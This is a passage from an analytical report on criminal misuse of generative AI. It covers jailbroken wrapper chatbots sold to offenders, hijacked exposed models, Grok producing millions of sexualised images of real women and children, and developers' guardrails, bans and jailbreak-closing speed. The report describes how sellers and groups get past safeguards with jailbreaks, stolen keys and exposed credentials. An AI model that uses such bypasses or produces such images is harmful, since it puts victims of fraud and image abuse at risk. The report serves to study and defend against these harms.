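In principle, then, a single company could have disrupted most of the market they found. OpenAI soon disrupted part of it, apparently unintentionally, when it retired two old models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, in January 2024. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working, without anyone having to identify the sellers or find their servers.

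Cutting off a shared supplier works well only if sellers can't easily replace it. The alternatives were poor in 2023, when the two uncensored open-weight models in the study were worse than the Davinci models at writing malicious code and phishing emails. By 2026 sellers had thousands of open-weight models to choose from, many of them far more capable. A wrapper's owner can also switch to another hosted model by changing a few lines of code. Developers can still cut off many services at once, but more of those services will probably come back than in 2023.

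The products of 2023 were also not very good. The team asked nine services for programs that would exploit two known flaws. Of the programs they produced, 22 compiled, but none of those worked. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78 per cent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5. Price did not reliably indicate quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. These results are weak evidence about services built on current models.

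### Three products from 2026

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026) examines Kriminal, a chatbot on the open web that anyone can find through Google. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports Sophos's research into Luciferus, which a member of the vetted forum Exploit advertised on 24 August. The table compares Kriminal and Luciferus with Trim's tool.

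| | Kriminal | Luciferus | AI Pentest Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 a month | $35 to $75 a month in the advert, $22 to $47.14 on the website | Free for the first 50 testers |
| Seller's claims | Its own unfiltered AI, able to write exploits, trace money and build false identities | Its own model with 120 billion parameters and no ethical limits | Scans a site and reports its flaws, using Claude and the open-weight model GLM-5 |
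| What researchers verified | The site's code names Grok as the main model | It answered one request for malware; nobody ran the code | That Trim made the posts |

Kriminal relies on xAI's models, although its seller told potential customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown established this by reading the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser. The code names xAI as the main supplier for all chats and links to the page where Kriminal's operators buy more credit. The chatbot also said it was Grok when asked, but that is weaker evidence because chatbots often get their own identity wrong. ThreatDown somewhat overstates the product's capability by calling it frontier AI, since the code lists versions of Grok 3, a model from early 2025.

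Kriminal rents almost everything else too, from web hosting to its cryptocurrency checkout. ThreatDown thinks this makes it resilient, because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation and defenders would have to complain to about a dozen companies. But losing a single supplier could stop Kriminal, since it can't take money without the checkout and loses its main product without Grok. The effect would depend on how quickly the operators could find a replacement. They could probably replace the model very quickly, because the code already connects to two other models through a reseller. xAI's terms forbid both jailbreaking and resale, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company hasn't said whether it has acted against the accounts.

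Luciferus would be harder to cut off if, as Sophos suspects with low confidence, it runs on a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. No developer could then patch it or close the seller's account. When Sophos asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control someone else's computer, Luciferus supplied source code with an explanation in Russian. The test confirms that it answers such requests, but not that the code works or is any better than the ready-made scripts that beginners can already download.

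The evidence for Trim's tool is the weakest. Maor describes it as commercially deployed, but Trim was giving away access and looking for partners to help him make money from it. The tool also relies heavily on fourteen conventional scanning tools, so it is hard to know how much Claude adds. The guide's methods mostly disguise harmful requests as legitimate work. Trim told readers where to buy a Claude access key for $4, and Anthropic could presumably disable any such key it found.

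### Hijacked models

Some offenders avoid paying anyone by hijacking other people's unprotected AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like such a model. An attack tool found the decoy and sent it instructions to look for vulnerable computers, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

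This leaves the model's owner paying for the attackers' computing power, and the attackers have no account in their own name for a developer to close. There are many potential victims, as Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models.

Decoys give better evidence than adverts because they record what attackers do. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports three separate operators who used its decoys to run hacking tools between March and May 2026. But it is unclear how common such attacks are or how often they succeed. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most were only searches for models or tests of stolen keys. The decoy also had no model behind it to follow the instructions, so nobody knows how far the attack would have got.

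### Adverts, sales and working products

An advert shows only that someone hopes to sell something. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings that Lin and colleagues had found were still online, but five of the nine services they had obtained no longer worked, so counting adverts then would have overestimated the market.

Payments are better evidence, but they don't prove that the customer received anything. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT and never got access to any of them. Beginners may be especially easy to cheat. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says scammers often target would-be scammers who lack technical skill. Hughes and colleagues noticed more of this in 2026, usually fake offers of Claude access.

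Even a working product may have few serious users. Kriminal's seller claims on its home page to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of about eight messages per user. At the standard rate of ten cents a message, those messages would have brought in about $1,840. Subscriptions and extras could have earned more, but the usage figures come from the seller, who has no reason to understate them.

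Reviews are weak evidence that a tool works, because a seller can write them. Sophos has seen adverts for voice bots that supposedly copy a person's tone and rhythm on fraudulent phone calls, but the evidence that these bots work comes from sellers' claims and favourable reviews.

Connecting a service to a crime is harder still. Lin and colleagues compared the services' output with 71 real phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages and found no close match. None of the malicious code the services generated had appeared in VirusTotal, a large public database of suspicious files. These results are only weak evidence that nobody was using the services, because a chatbot rarely writes the same thing twice.

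Security companies benefit when customers are alarmed, and ThreatDown's article on Kriminal ends by offering a report that tells companies they have six months to prepare. The article's main finding, that Kriminal is a resold Grok, is more credible than its tone, because other researchers can check the code and because a purpose-built criminal model would be more alarming.

### From cybercriminals to extremists

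Services can also spread abilities to groups that have other uses for them. In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Neves (2026) argues that violent extremists are well behind cybercriminals in using AI but are starting to get tools from them. Islamic State supporters, for example, have asked each other for advice on using dark AI.

The main meeting place is the Com, a loose online network whose members include hackers, sexual extortionists and people who promote violence for its own sake. Some belong to several of these groups, much as bridgers on Dread take part in several stages of fraud. A hacker in the Com may already be in the same Telegram channel as extremist customers.

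Neves's team found people in these channels advertising AI tools for exposing victims' home addresses, sending armed police to their homes with false emergency calls, and producing child sexual abuse material. One website promised to find a person's private details "in seconds". It had monthly plans and a login page, like an ordinary software company's site, but an earlier version had listed the administrator of a sexual extortion channel as a contact. Another channel announced a partnership with the developer of a tool that would search databases for victims and control malware on their computers.

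Someone who buys a tool like the first of these doesn't need to know where leaked data is kept or how to search it. A group called Storm-2139 sold know-how in a similar way. It used exposed login details to get round the guardrails on Microsoft's OpenAI service, then sold others account access, the bypass and detailed instructions for making sexual images of celebrities in one purchase.

Neves documents adverts and giveaways much better than purchases or attacks, so the number of extremists who have gained an ability this way is unknown. At least one of the tools was still in development. Shared membership is better established, and it makes the transfer plausible because buyers are more likely to trust a seller from their own group.

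Some sellers in the Com give away access to spread a tool among people they know, which makes the trade harder to interrupt because payment companies have no sale to block. Neves also points out that AI companies tend to have separate teams for cybercrime and extremism. A team that looks only for fraud may close a seller's account without noticing who the customers were.

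## Why sexual image abuse spread faster than AI-assisted hacking

Generative AI has made both hacking and sexual image abuse easier, but as far as anyone can measure, many more people without technical skill have taken up sexual image abuse. A customer who rents a hacking tool still has to choose a victim, act on what the tool finds and turn the result into money, while a teenager who fakes a nude picture of a classmate only has to post it somewhere.

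### A shorter script

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the four steps that faking a sexual image of a real person used to take. The offender got hold of a tool, found a photograph of the target, generated the image in private and then posted it somewhere else. Breaking into a company's computers for money usually takes longer:

| | Faking a sexual image | Hacking for money |
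|---|---|---|
| Steps | Get a tool, find a photograph, generate, post | Find a weakness, break in, avoid notice, steal or lock data, collect payment, launder it |
| What AI does | All of the step that used to need skill | Parts of several steps |
| How the offender knows it worked | By looking at the picture | Often only with some expertise |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A few seconds | The target may notice and close the gap |
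| Cashing out | Unnecessary, except for blackmail or sale | Essential |

An offence with more steps is less likely to succeed because the offender has to get past every one. If an offender gets past each step half the time, a one-step offence succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts, a four-step offence in about 6 per cent and a six-step offence in less than 2 per cent.

Quick feedback also helps image abuse spread faster. Anyone can see that a picture has an extra arm and try again at once, but a beginner often can't tell which part of a chatbot-written program is broken.

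Someone who wants the image for its own sake, or to humiliate the target, also doesn't need a bank account to receive money, so a shortage of money mules can't limit this offence as it can limit romance fraud.

### Learning on dark-web forums

Early users could see that a picture was wrong but often needed help to fix it. *Artificial intelligence-produced child sexual abuse material*, by Davy and Lundrigan of Anglia Ruskin University, examines how members of dark-web child abuse forums discussed AI in 2023. They searched a text-only archive for English-language content that mentioned AI. The search returned 19,951 results from ten forums, including 9,238 posts, and they analysed a sample of 600 for recurring themes.

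Community members taught themselves from tutorials, asked more experienced members where to start, and got advice when pictures came out deformed. Some then posted their results and urged others to try. Davy (2024), in *AI-produced child sexual abuse material*, calls this an "upskilling loop", in which people see the material, learn to make it and encourage the next group. The people making the images were not AI specialists, but other members called them "artists".

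A finished picture also advertises the method, whereas fraudsters, who hide their earnings, give each other much less to see.

Forum members had mixed reactions. Some lost interest when they learned that an image was not real, and some wanted to keep AI material off the forums. Others hoped for more realistic images and for interactive material.

The study is better evidence of how members learned than of how many succeeded. Davy and Lundrigan don't explain how they chose the 600 results or report how common each attitude was. More than a third of the results came from one forum. The posts they found made up about 1.3 per cent of the English-language posts on these forums that year, and people who tried AI without mentioning it would not appear. Still, the requests for help show there was a skill barrier in 2023. One member who considered himself fairly technical had no idea where to begin.

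### What the IWF and NCMEC have counted

In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds online child abuse material and works to remove it, found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that 27 per cent of them were illegal under UK law. That share appears to refer only to the images that IWF analysts assessed, so 27 per cent of 20,000 would not give the number of illegal images.

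The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of suspected child exploitation in the United States, mostly from technology companies. Its figures and the IWF's have both risen since, but at very different rates:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC: reports linked to AI, without Amazon's bulk reports | 4,700 | 67,000 | Over 400,000 |
| IWF: reports containing realistic AI material | – | 193 | 491 |
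| IWF: AI images and videos | – | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| IWF: videos only | – | 13 | 3,443 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a full total of 1.5 million reports for 2025. But Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of them after checking data for training AI models, and those contained no usable information about offenders or victims. The total rose 22-fold from 67,000 the previous year, or about sixfold if Amazon's reports are excluded.

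NCMEC links more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports to people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* suggests that about 145,000 of these involved people using AI on an existing abuse file. About 30,000 involved attempts to generate material, and about 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed it. In another 200,000 reports, NCMEC could not tell how the person had used AI.

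The IWF found only 14 per cent more AI images and videos in 2025 than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, to 4,586. Offenders may not have made fewer images, because the IWF can count only what its analysts find, and much of the material circulates in encrypted groups. The shift to video is clearer, and it made the material more severe. In the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), 65 per cent of the AI videos fall into the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

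The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records that the number of reports containing realistic AI material rose by 154 per cent, much faster than the number of files. One report can contain a single picture or hundreds, so the two figures don't conflict.

In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports to a British removal service about sexual images they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

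### The supply of adult deepfakes

MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes of adults that closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that the face-swapping software of that period took considerable expertise. A few skilled makers therefore supplied a large audience.

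Downloadable models later let more people make their own images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models, each adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96 per cent depicted women. New models appeared faster after a company released a new open-weight image generator in August 2024.

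Download counts don't show how many images people made or whether the images were sexual. *Deepfakes on Demand* found signs of sexual intent in many of the models' descriptions, but buyers don't always state it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) covers a section of one model-sharing site where users offer rewards for custom work. Of the 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 targeted women, but only 24 were openly sexual.

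Nudification sites removed most of the remaining work. Gibson and colleagues audited 20 of them in 2025 and found that customers needed little more than a photograph and paid as little as six cents an image. Adapting a model to one person had taken about 20 photographs, which made celebrities the easiest targets, but a tool that works from one photograph can be used against almost anyone.

Cui and colleagues looked for the effect on a 4chan board where people ask others to make such images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 sexual images and videos, of which 55.8 per cent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because the earlier research drew on MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also wrong in about one case in eight.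 The size of the shift is uncertain, but the board clearly had many targets who were not celebrities.

The specialist route remained slow for people who couldn't make images themselves. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. They found 17,702 requests for images, of which only 62 (0.4 per cent) were met. The true share is probably higher because their software missed some replies, but requesters still couldn't count on getting an image.

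Some of these users learned to make images instead. Among the few who posted under a name, 71 became makers during the study, and 40 of them had first dealt with an "educator", someone who shared guides or answered technical questions. This fits the dark-web loop that Davy described. It doesn't prove that educators caused users to become makers, because people who are about to start making images have good reason to seek out educators.

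### The Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. When users mention it in a reply, it answers in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI introduced image editing, and late that month users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs that others had posted.

| Date | What happened | Measured volume |
|---|---|---|
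| 22–30 December 2025 | Requests to undress people begin to spread | 311,762 Grok images of all kinds |
| 31 December–8 January | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use surges | Over 4.4 million images, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits image creation to paying users | – |
| 14 January | X restricts images of real people in revealing clothing | – |
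| 19 February–27 March | Abuse continues at a lower level | About 3 per cent of sampled image conversations |

Conger and colleagues, writing in the *New York Times*, based the figure of 1.8 million on an analysis of 525,000 of the images by two AI models, with people checking a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and judged 65 per cent to be sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group applied this share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, which gives about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 such images in total.

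The two totals differ partly because the *Times* counted only women, while the campaign group also counted men and children. The group's definition included swimwear, and neither total shows how many of the people pictured had consented. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported a similar finding from an early sample of 20,000 images, in which 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing. Only 6 per cent showed a recognisable public figure.

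Early estimates of the pace were far too low. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a company that saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the stream it monitored. The *Times* total averages about 140 sexualised images a minute over the nine days.

Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok reduced the four-step script to one step. The tool and the photograph were already on the platform, and Grok posted the result in public, often under the target's own post. Users didn't have to install anything, find a seller or join a forum.

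Some know-how still spread. The Guardian reported that X users coached one another on wording, and people on Telegram also exchanged tips. But the simplest requests needed no coaching, because every request appeared in public beside its result, and anyone reading the thread could copy the request.

Abuse continued after X's restrictions. Fontana and colleagues collected a roughly random sample of Grok's public conversations in February and March. Grok had made an image in 50,041 of them, and in 1,526 of those (3 per cent) it had fulfilled an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. The *Times* estimate of 41 per cent is not comparable, because it covered any sexualised picture of a woman.

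The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. A fifth of these users were responsible for more than one case each, and they accounted for 56 per cent of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth of all cases. Nobody has published equivalent figures for early January, so it isn't clear whether casual users had dropped out or a small group had dominated from the beginning.

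### Comparing the speeds

| Source | Period | Images or videos | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes | Everything hosted at its 2023 peak | 43,000 | Unknown |
| 4chan request board | 41 days in early 2026 | 24,105 | About 590 |
| Grok's account on X | Nine days from 31 December 2025 | At least 1.8 million | About 200,000 |

At its average rate, Grok took about five hours to post as many sexualised images as MrDeepFakes had videos, a collection built up over a much longer time. However, the videos were explicit and took more work to make, while many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear. Even if only one in a hundred of Grok's sexualised images had been as explicit as those on the 4chan board, Grok would still have produced more than three times as many such images a day as the board did.

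Nobody has a comparable count of AI-assisted break-ins, so the two kinds of misuse have to be compared by how long beginners took to benefit from AI. Grok's users needed a few days to start making sexual images. By July 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, Hughes and colleagues had found little sign that AI was helping beginners hack.

This section compares how many people gained an ability, not how much damage they did. One skilled intruder can expose the records of millions of people, and the cases Anthropic documented show that some offenders have gained a great deal from AI.

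### Other possible explanations

Perhaps more people want sexual images than want to hack. Thousands of unmet requests on 4chan show that the demand existed before Grok. People may also be more willing to type a request on a familiar social network than to attack a company, especially if they don't think of the request as an offence. These differences probably explain part of the gap in numbers. They can't explain the timing, because the same demand had existed for years while few people were making the images.

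Weak laws are a less convincing explanation. Child abuse material is illegal in the UK however it is made, just as hacking is, yet both the IWF and NCMEC have recorded growth. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tests whether the output of three deepfake sites fell after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and MrDeepFakes closed soon afterwards. It uses a weighted mix of comparison data to estimate what output would have been without these events. Actual output stayed at or above that estimate on every site. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, and the study provides little evidence about what sustained enforcement might do.

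Platform reach is a stronger rival explanation. Grok could already edit photographs before Musk's post on 31 December, but it made 14 times as many images in the next nine days as in the previous nine. Some of those earlier days may predate the editing feature, so the ratio may exaggerate the effect of publicity. Even so, a tool that is easy to use will not produce millions of images if few people have heard of it. X supplied the audience, the photographs and a place to post the results.

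X gave users both an easy tool and an audience, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Grok's own app and website offer a partial test because they still let users make sexual images in private after X restricted the public account. If the volume there stayed high, that would suggest ease of use mattered more than having an audience, but no one outside xAI has the figures.

Mainstream products explain only part of the spread. IWF analysts have seen dark-web groups warn members not to use hosted models for child abuse material, and some forums ban people who do, because they fear that a company could identify them. These groups depend on tools they can run themselves, so they also depend on the slower learning that Davy and Lundrigan described. Yet the number of AI abuse videos the IWF found rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year. Specialist communities can also move quickly once the software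 automates more of the process.

The gap may also look wider than it is because images are easier to count. Everything Grok posted on X came from one public account, so researchers knew that AI had made it. A stolen password or a piece of malware has no comparable sign that AI was involved. But detection of AI images is still far from complete. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies reporting files had marked only about 11,000.

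Better counting is therefore a good reason to distrust any exact ratio between the two offences, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Companies usually notice when ransomware locks their computers, so a wave of successful attacks by beginners should have shown up in incident records even if nobody could tell which attackers had used AI. Sophos's incident records showed no such wave.

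If hacking has spread more slowly mainly because it takes more steps, it could spread in the same way as sexual image abuse once a single product carries out most of them. Agents that find a flaw and plan how to exploit it already combine two of those steps. A beginner who wants money would still have to collect and launder it, so the first to benefit may be people who only want to cause damage or embarrass someone.

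## What developers can interrupt

The company that runs a hosted model can change it after release, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026. By then, users had made millions of sexualised images. Developers can also act earlier. Each of their choices affects particular steps of a crime script and has some downside for legitimate users.

| Developer's choice | Step it affects | Cost to legitimate users |
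|---|---|---|
| What to release, and in what form | Getting a tool | Some people go without a useful model |
| Who gets access | Getting a tool | Identity checks, fees and exclusion |
| What the model refuses | Making content or code | Refusals of harmless requests |
| How to detect misuse | Any step that uses the model | Less privacy, and mistaken bans |
| How fast to close a shared jailbreak | Learning a method from others | More false alarms after a fix |
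| What to pass on | Steps outside the model, such as cashing out | Less privacy, and mistakes that follow a person elsewhere |

### Release and access

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then compromised in June by releasing one underlying model in two forms (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong guardrails against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Someone who wants to use Mythos 5 for an attack has to get into a partner organisation or steal its access, which is much harder than opening an account.

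Defenders outside the programme are worse off, but the harm is hard to measure because nobody records the flaws that a hospital or a small software firm would have fixed with a better model.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on checking who its users are and less on restricting what its models do, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's reason, given in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is that a request to find vulnerabilities in a program reads the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

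OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get standard guardrails. Verified defenders get fewer refusals when they review code, analyse malware or check that a fix works, but the model should still refuse to help them steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as authorised break-in tests. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable, so an offender who obtained it would benefit mostly from the reduced refusals.

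The programme is now called Daybreak, and its rules show some of the burden on honest users. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. It turns away under-18s and people in some regions, and its support staff can't overturn or explain a failed check. Some approved users also lost access because of a technical error by OpenAI, and had to reapply with no guarantee of success. The rules are stricter for stronger models, so people on the lower tier get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the more capable Astra.

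The security key protects accounts from phishing, but it may also make them harder to resell. Forum members have asked as much as $600 for accounts with fewer restrictions, and a buyer who receives only a password could not sign in without the key. A seller could still mail the key to the buyer, or run the buyer's requests for a fee.

Access rules can also shut out people they were not meant to exclude. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

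### What the model refuses

Fable 5's guardrails include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups. "Dual use" means attackers and defenders need the same help.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data | Block |
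| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, training courses | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, therefore can't use Fable 5 for much of their job. The blocking affects each programmer less, but there are far more programmers. Suppose 100 in every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Anthropic chose to accept more false alarms for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. It reduces the disruption by sending blocked requests to an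 older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Refusals work best where a request reveals its purpose, as a request for ransomware does. Fraud is harder to recognize, because a romance scammer's message may read like one from a lonely person. Anthropic's hacking classifiers don't cover ordinary scams, although the company has separate classifiers for some other kinds of misuse. This gap matters because the forum evidence suggests that offenders have benefited most from AI in crimes of deception.

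### Friction on the forums

The best evidence that guardrails slow ordinary offenders comes from the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues read. Members had some early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. They began discussing older open-weight models, which they could run offline and still jailbreak with well-known methods. But these models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave worse results. In 2026 members were still looking for jailbreaks for the mainstream models, and the methods had become more elaborate.

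Hughes and colleagues argue that guardrails can be useful even when they are fairly easy to get round, because the extra time and cost make large-scale misuse harder. For example, a spammer who needs a new jailbreak every week can't promise customers a reliable service.

Nobody timed how long the jailbreaks lasted, so the lifetimes are members' impressions, and some jailbreaks may have stopped working only because a developer replaced the model. The move to offline models is stronger evidence that developers made jailbreaking harder. Some members liked offline models for privacy, but fewer would have accepted the worse results if the better models had remained easy to jailbreak.

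Experts have much less trouble jailbreaking models. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, within six hours of testing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

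Capable offenders also get past guardrails. In the Russian-aligned spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted, the operators used Claude to alter and redeploy their malware whenever security products detected it. Guardrails therefore seem to hold back forum beginners much more than skilled and patient attackers.

### The price of getting round a guardrail

Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring some guardrails by the price of illicit image services. In the second quarter of 2023, one forum member was selling faked nude images for $1 each, or 90 for $75. When mainstream image generators refuse such requests, people who know another way to make the images can sell them, but customers have little reason to pay if a popular tool makes them for anyone who asks. A rising price would therefore suggest that guardrails were getting stronger.

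By 2025 some nudification sites charged as little as six cents an image. Much weaker guardrails could explain that price, but so could cheaper computing, better open-weight generators, or automated sites replacing people who took orders by hand. Prices can also rise without guardrails changing, if payment companies cut sellers off or the police make arrests. Customers may not pay the advertised price, either.

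The price also doesn't measure how well any one developer is doing. Customers go to the cheapest adequate source, so the price depends mostly on the least protected tool that can do the job. If nine companies strengthened their guardrails and a tenth did not, the price might hardly change.

Analysts could reduce these problems by tracking the price of one standard product over time and comparing it with the price of legal custom images, which have similar computing costs. The Grok episode would make a good test. Prices should have fallen when Grok began making sexualised images on request, and partly recovered when X restricted it. For hacking, a better measure may be how much more buyers pay for a less restricted account, because both accounts use the same model, one with fewer guardrails.

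### Detecting misuse and closing accounts

A developer that misses one harmful request may still notice a pattern across many conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff use automated detection, public information and tips from partners to investigate what a user was doing, and ban the accounts involved. These investigations and bans can interrupt any step that uses the model, though often only after the offence has begun.

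The number of bans is a poor guide to how much crime they prevent. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026. Anthropic banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures cover every kind of breach, including use from countries where Claude isn't available, so the eightfold rise doesn't mean eight times as many criminals were using Claude. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of hackers don't give a reliable total either, because Anthropic included only cases with enough detail to analyse.

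Users lodged 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 succeeded. That is about 11 per cent of appeals, but only 0.4 per cent of the number of bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some people who lose an account unfairly will go elsewhere without appealing.

Bans are less effective against offenders who use someone else's account. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, had stolen AI access keys during their break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Disabling a stolen key stops the thief but also interrupts work at the business that owns the key.

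In Anthropic's report, Fable and Mythos-class models appear in only one case, in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is consistent with the stronger guardrails working, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about the last two months of the period the report covers, and offenders may have found older models good enough.

### How long a shared jailbreak lasts

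The government's order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. While the model was still offline, CNAS noted that the severity was in dispute and that Anthropic had not fixed the problem immediately. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

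Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

Offenders can use a shared jailbreak only until the developer closes it. If each one lasts *L* days and the next takes *G* days to appear, one is available for *L* / (*L* + *G*) of the time. The numbers below are illustrative:

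| | Days it lasts | Days until the next | Share of time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fix | 7 | 14 | 33% |
| Fast fix | 2 | 14 | 12.5% |
| Slow fix, but jailbreaks are harder to find | 7 | 49 | 12.5% |
| Downloaded model | No limit | – | 100% |

In this example, closing jailbreaks in two days instead of seven reduces the share of time that a working jailbreak is available from a third to an eighth. To achieve the same result without faster fixes, the developer would have to make the next jailbreak take 49 days to appear. Neither approach helps once someone has a jailbreak for a downloaded model.

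Fast fixes work even better against beginners, who tend to hear of a method late. If news takes three days to reach them, they can use a jailbreak that lasts seven days for four days in every 21, or 19 per cent of the time. A jailbreak that lasts two days stops working before they hear of it.

However, offenders need only one model that works. If jailbreaks for three developers' models come and go independently, at least one is available 70 per cent of the time when each jailbreak lasts seven days, and 33 per cent of the time when each lasts two. Offenders can also keep what they make with a jailbreak, such as a program, after it stops working, but a scammer who needs a model to answer victims every day can't stockpile the answers.

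Private jailbreaks weaken the effect further, because a seller who keeps a method secret gives the developer fewer chances to notice it. If each method lasts 60 days and the seller takes 14 days to find another, the seller has a working jailbreak 81 per cent of the time, even if forum members have one only an eighth of the time. Fast fixes may encourage this secrecy, because a method posted on a forum soon stops working. The people who find jailbreaks then have more reason to sell access through a wrapper, which hides the method from customers. In that case, fast fixes would slow the spread of know-how but leave the paid service running.

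### Reporting jailbreaks privately

Researchers who find a jailbreak can tell the developer before offenders learn of it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking accounts for this. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily offenders can obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the top score on the last measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. CNAS proposes a similar rating for diffusion, which rises as a jailbreak spreads from one skilled team to anyone who can copy a published prompt. Both ratings could be too low if a criminal has already found the same method and kept it secret.

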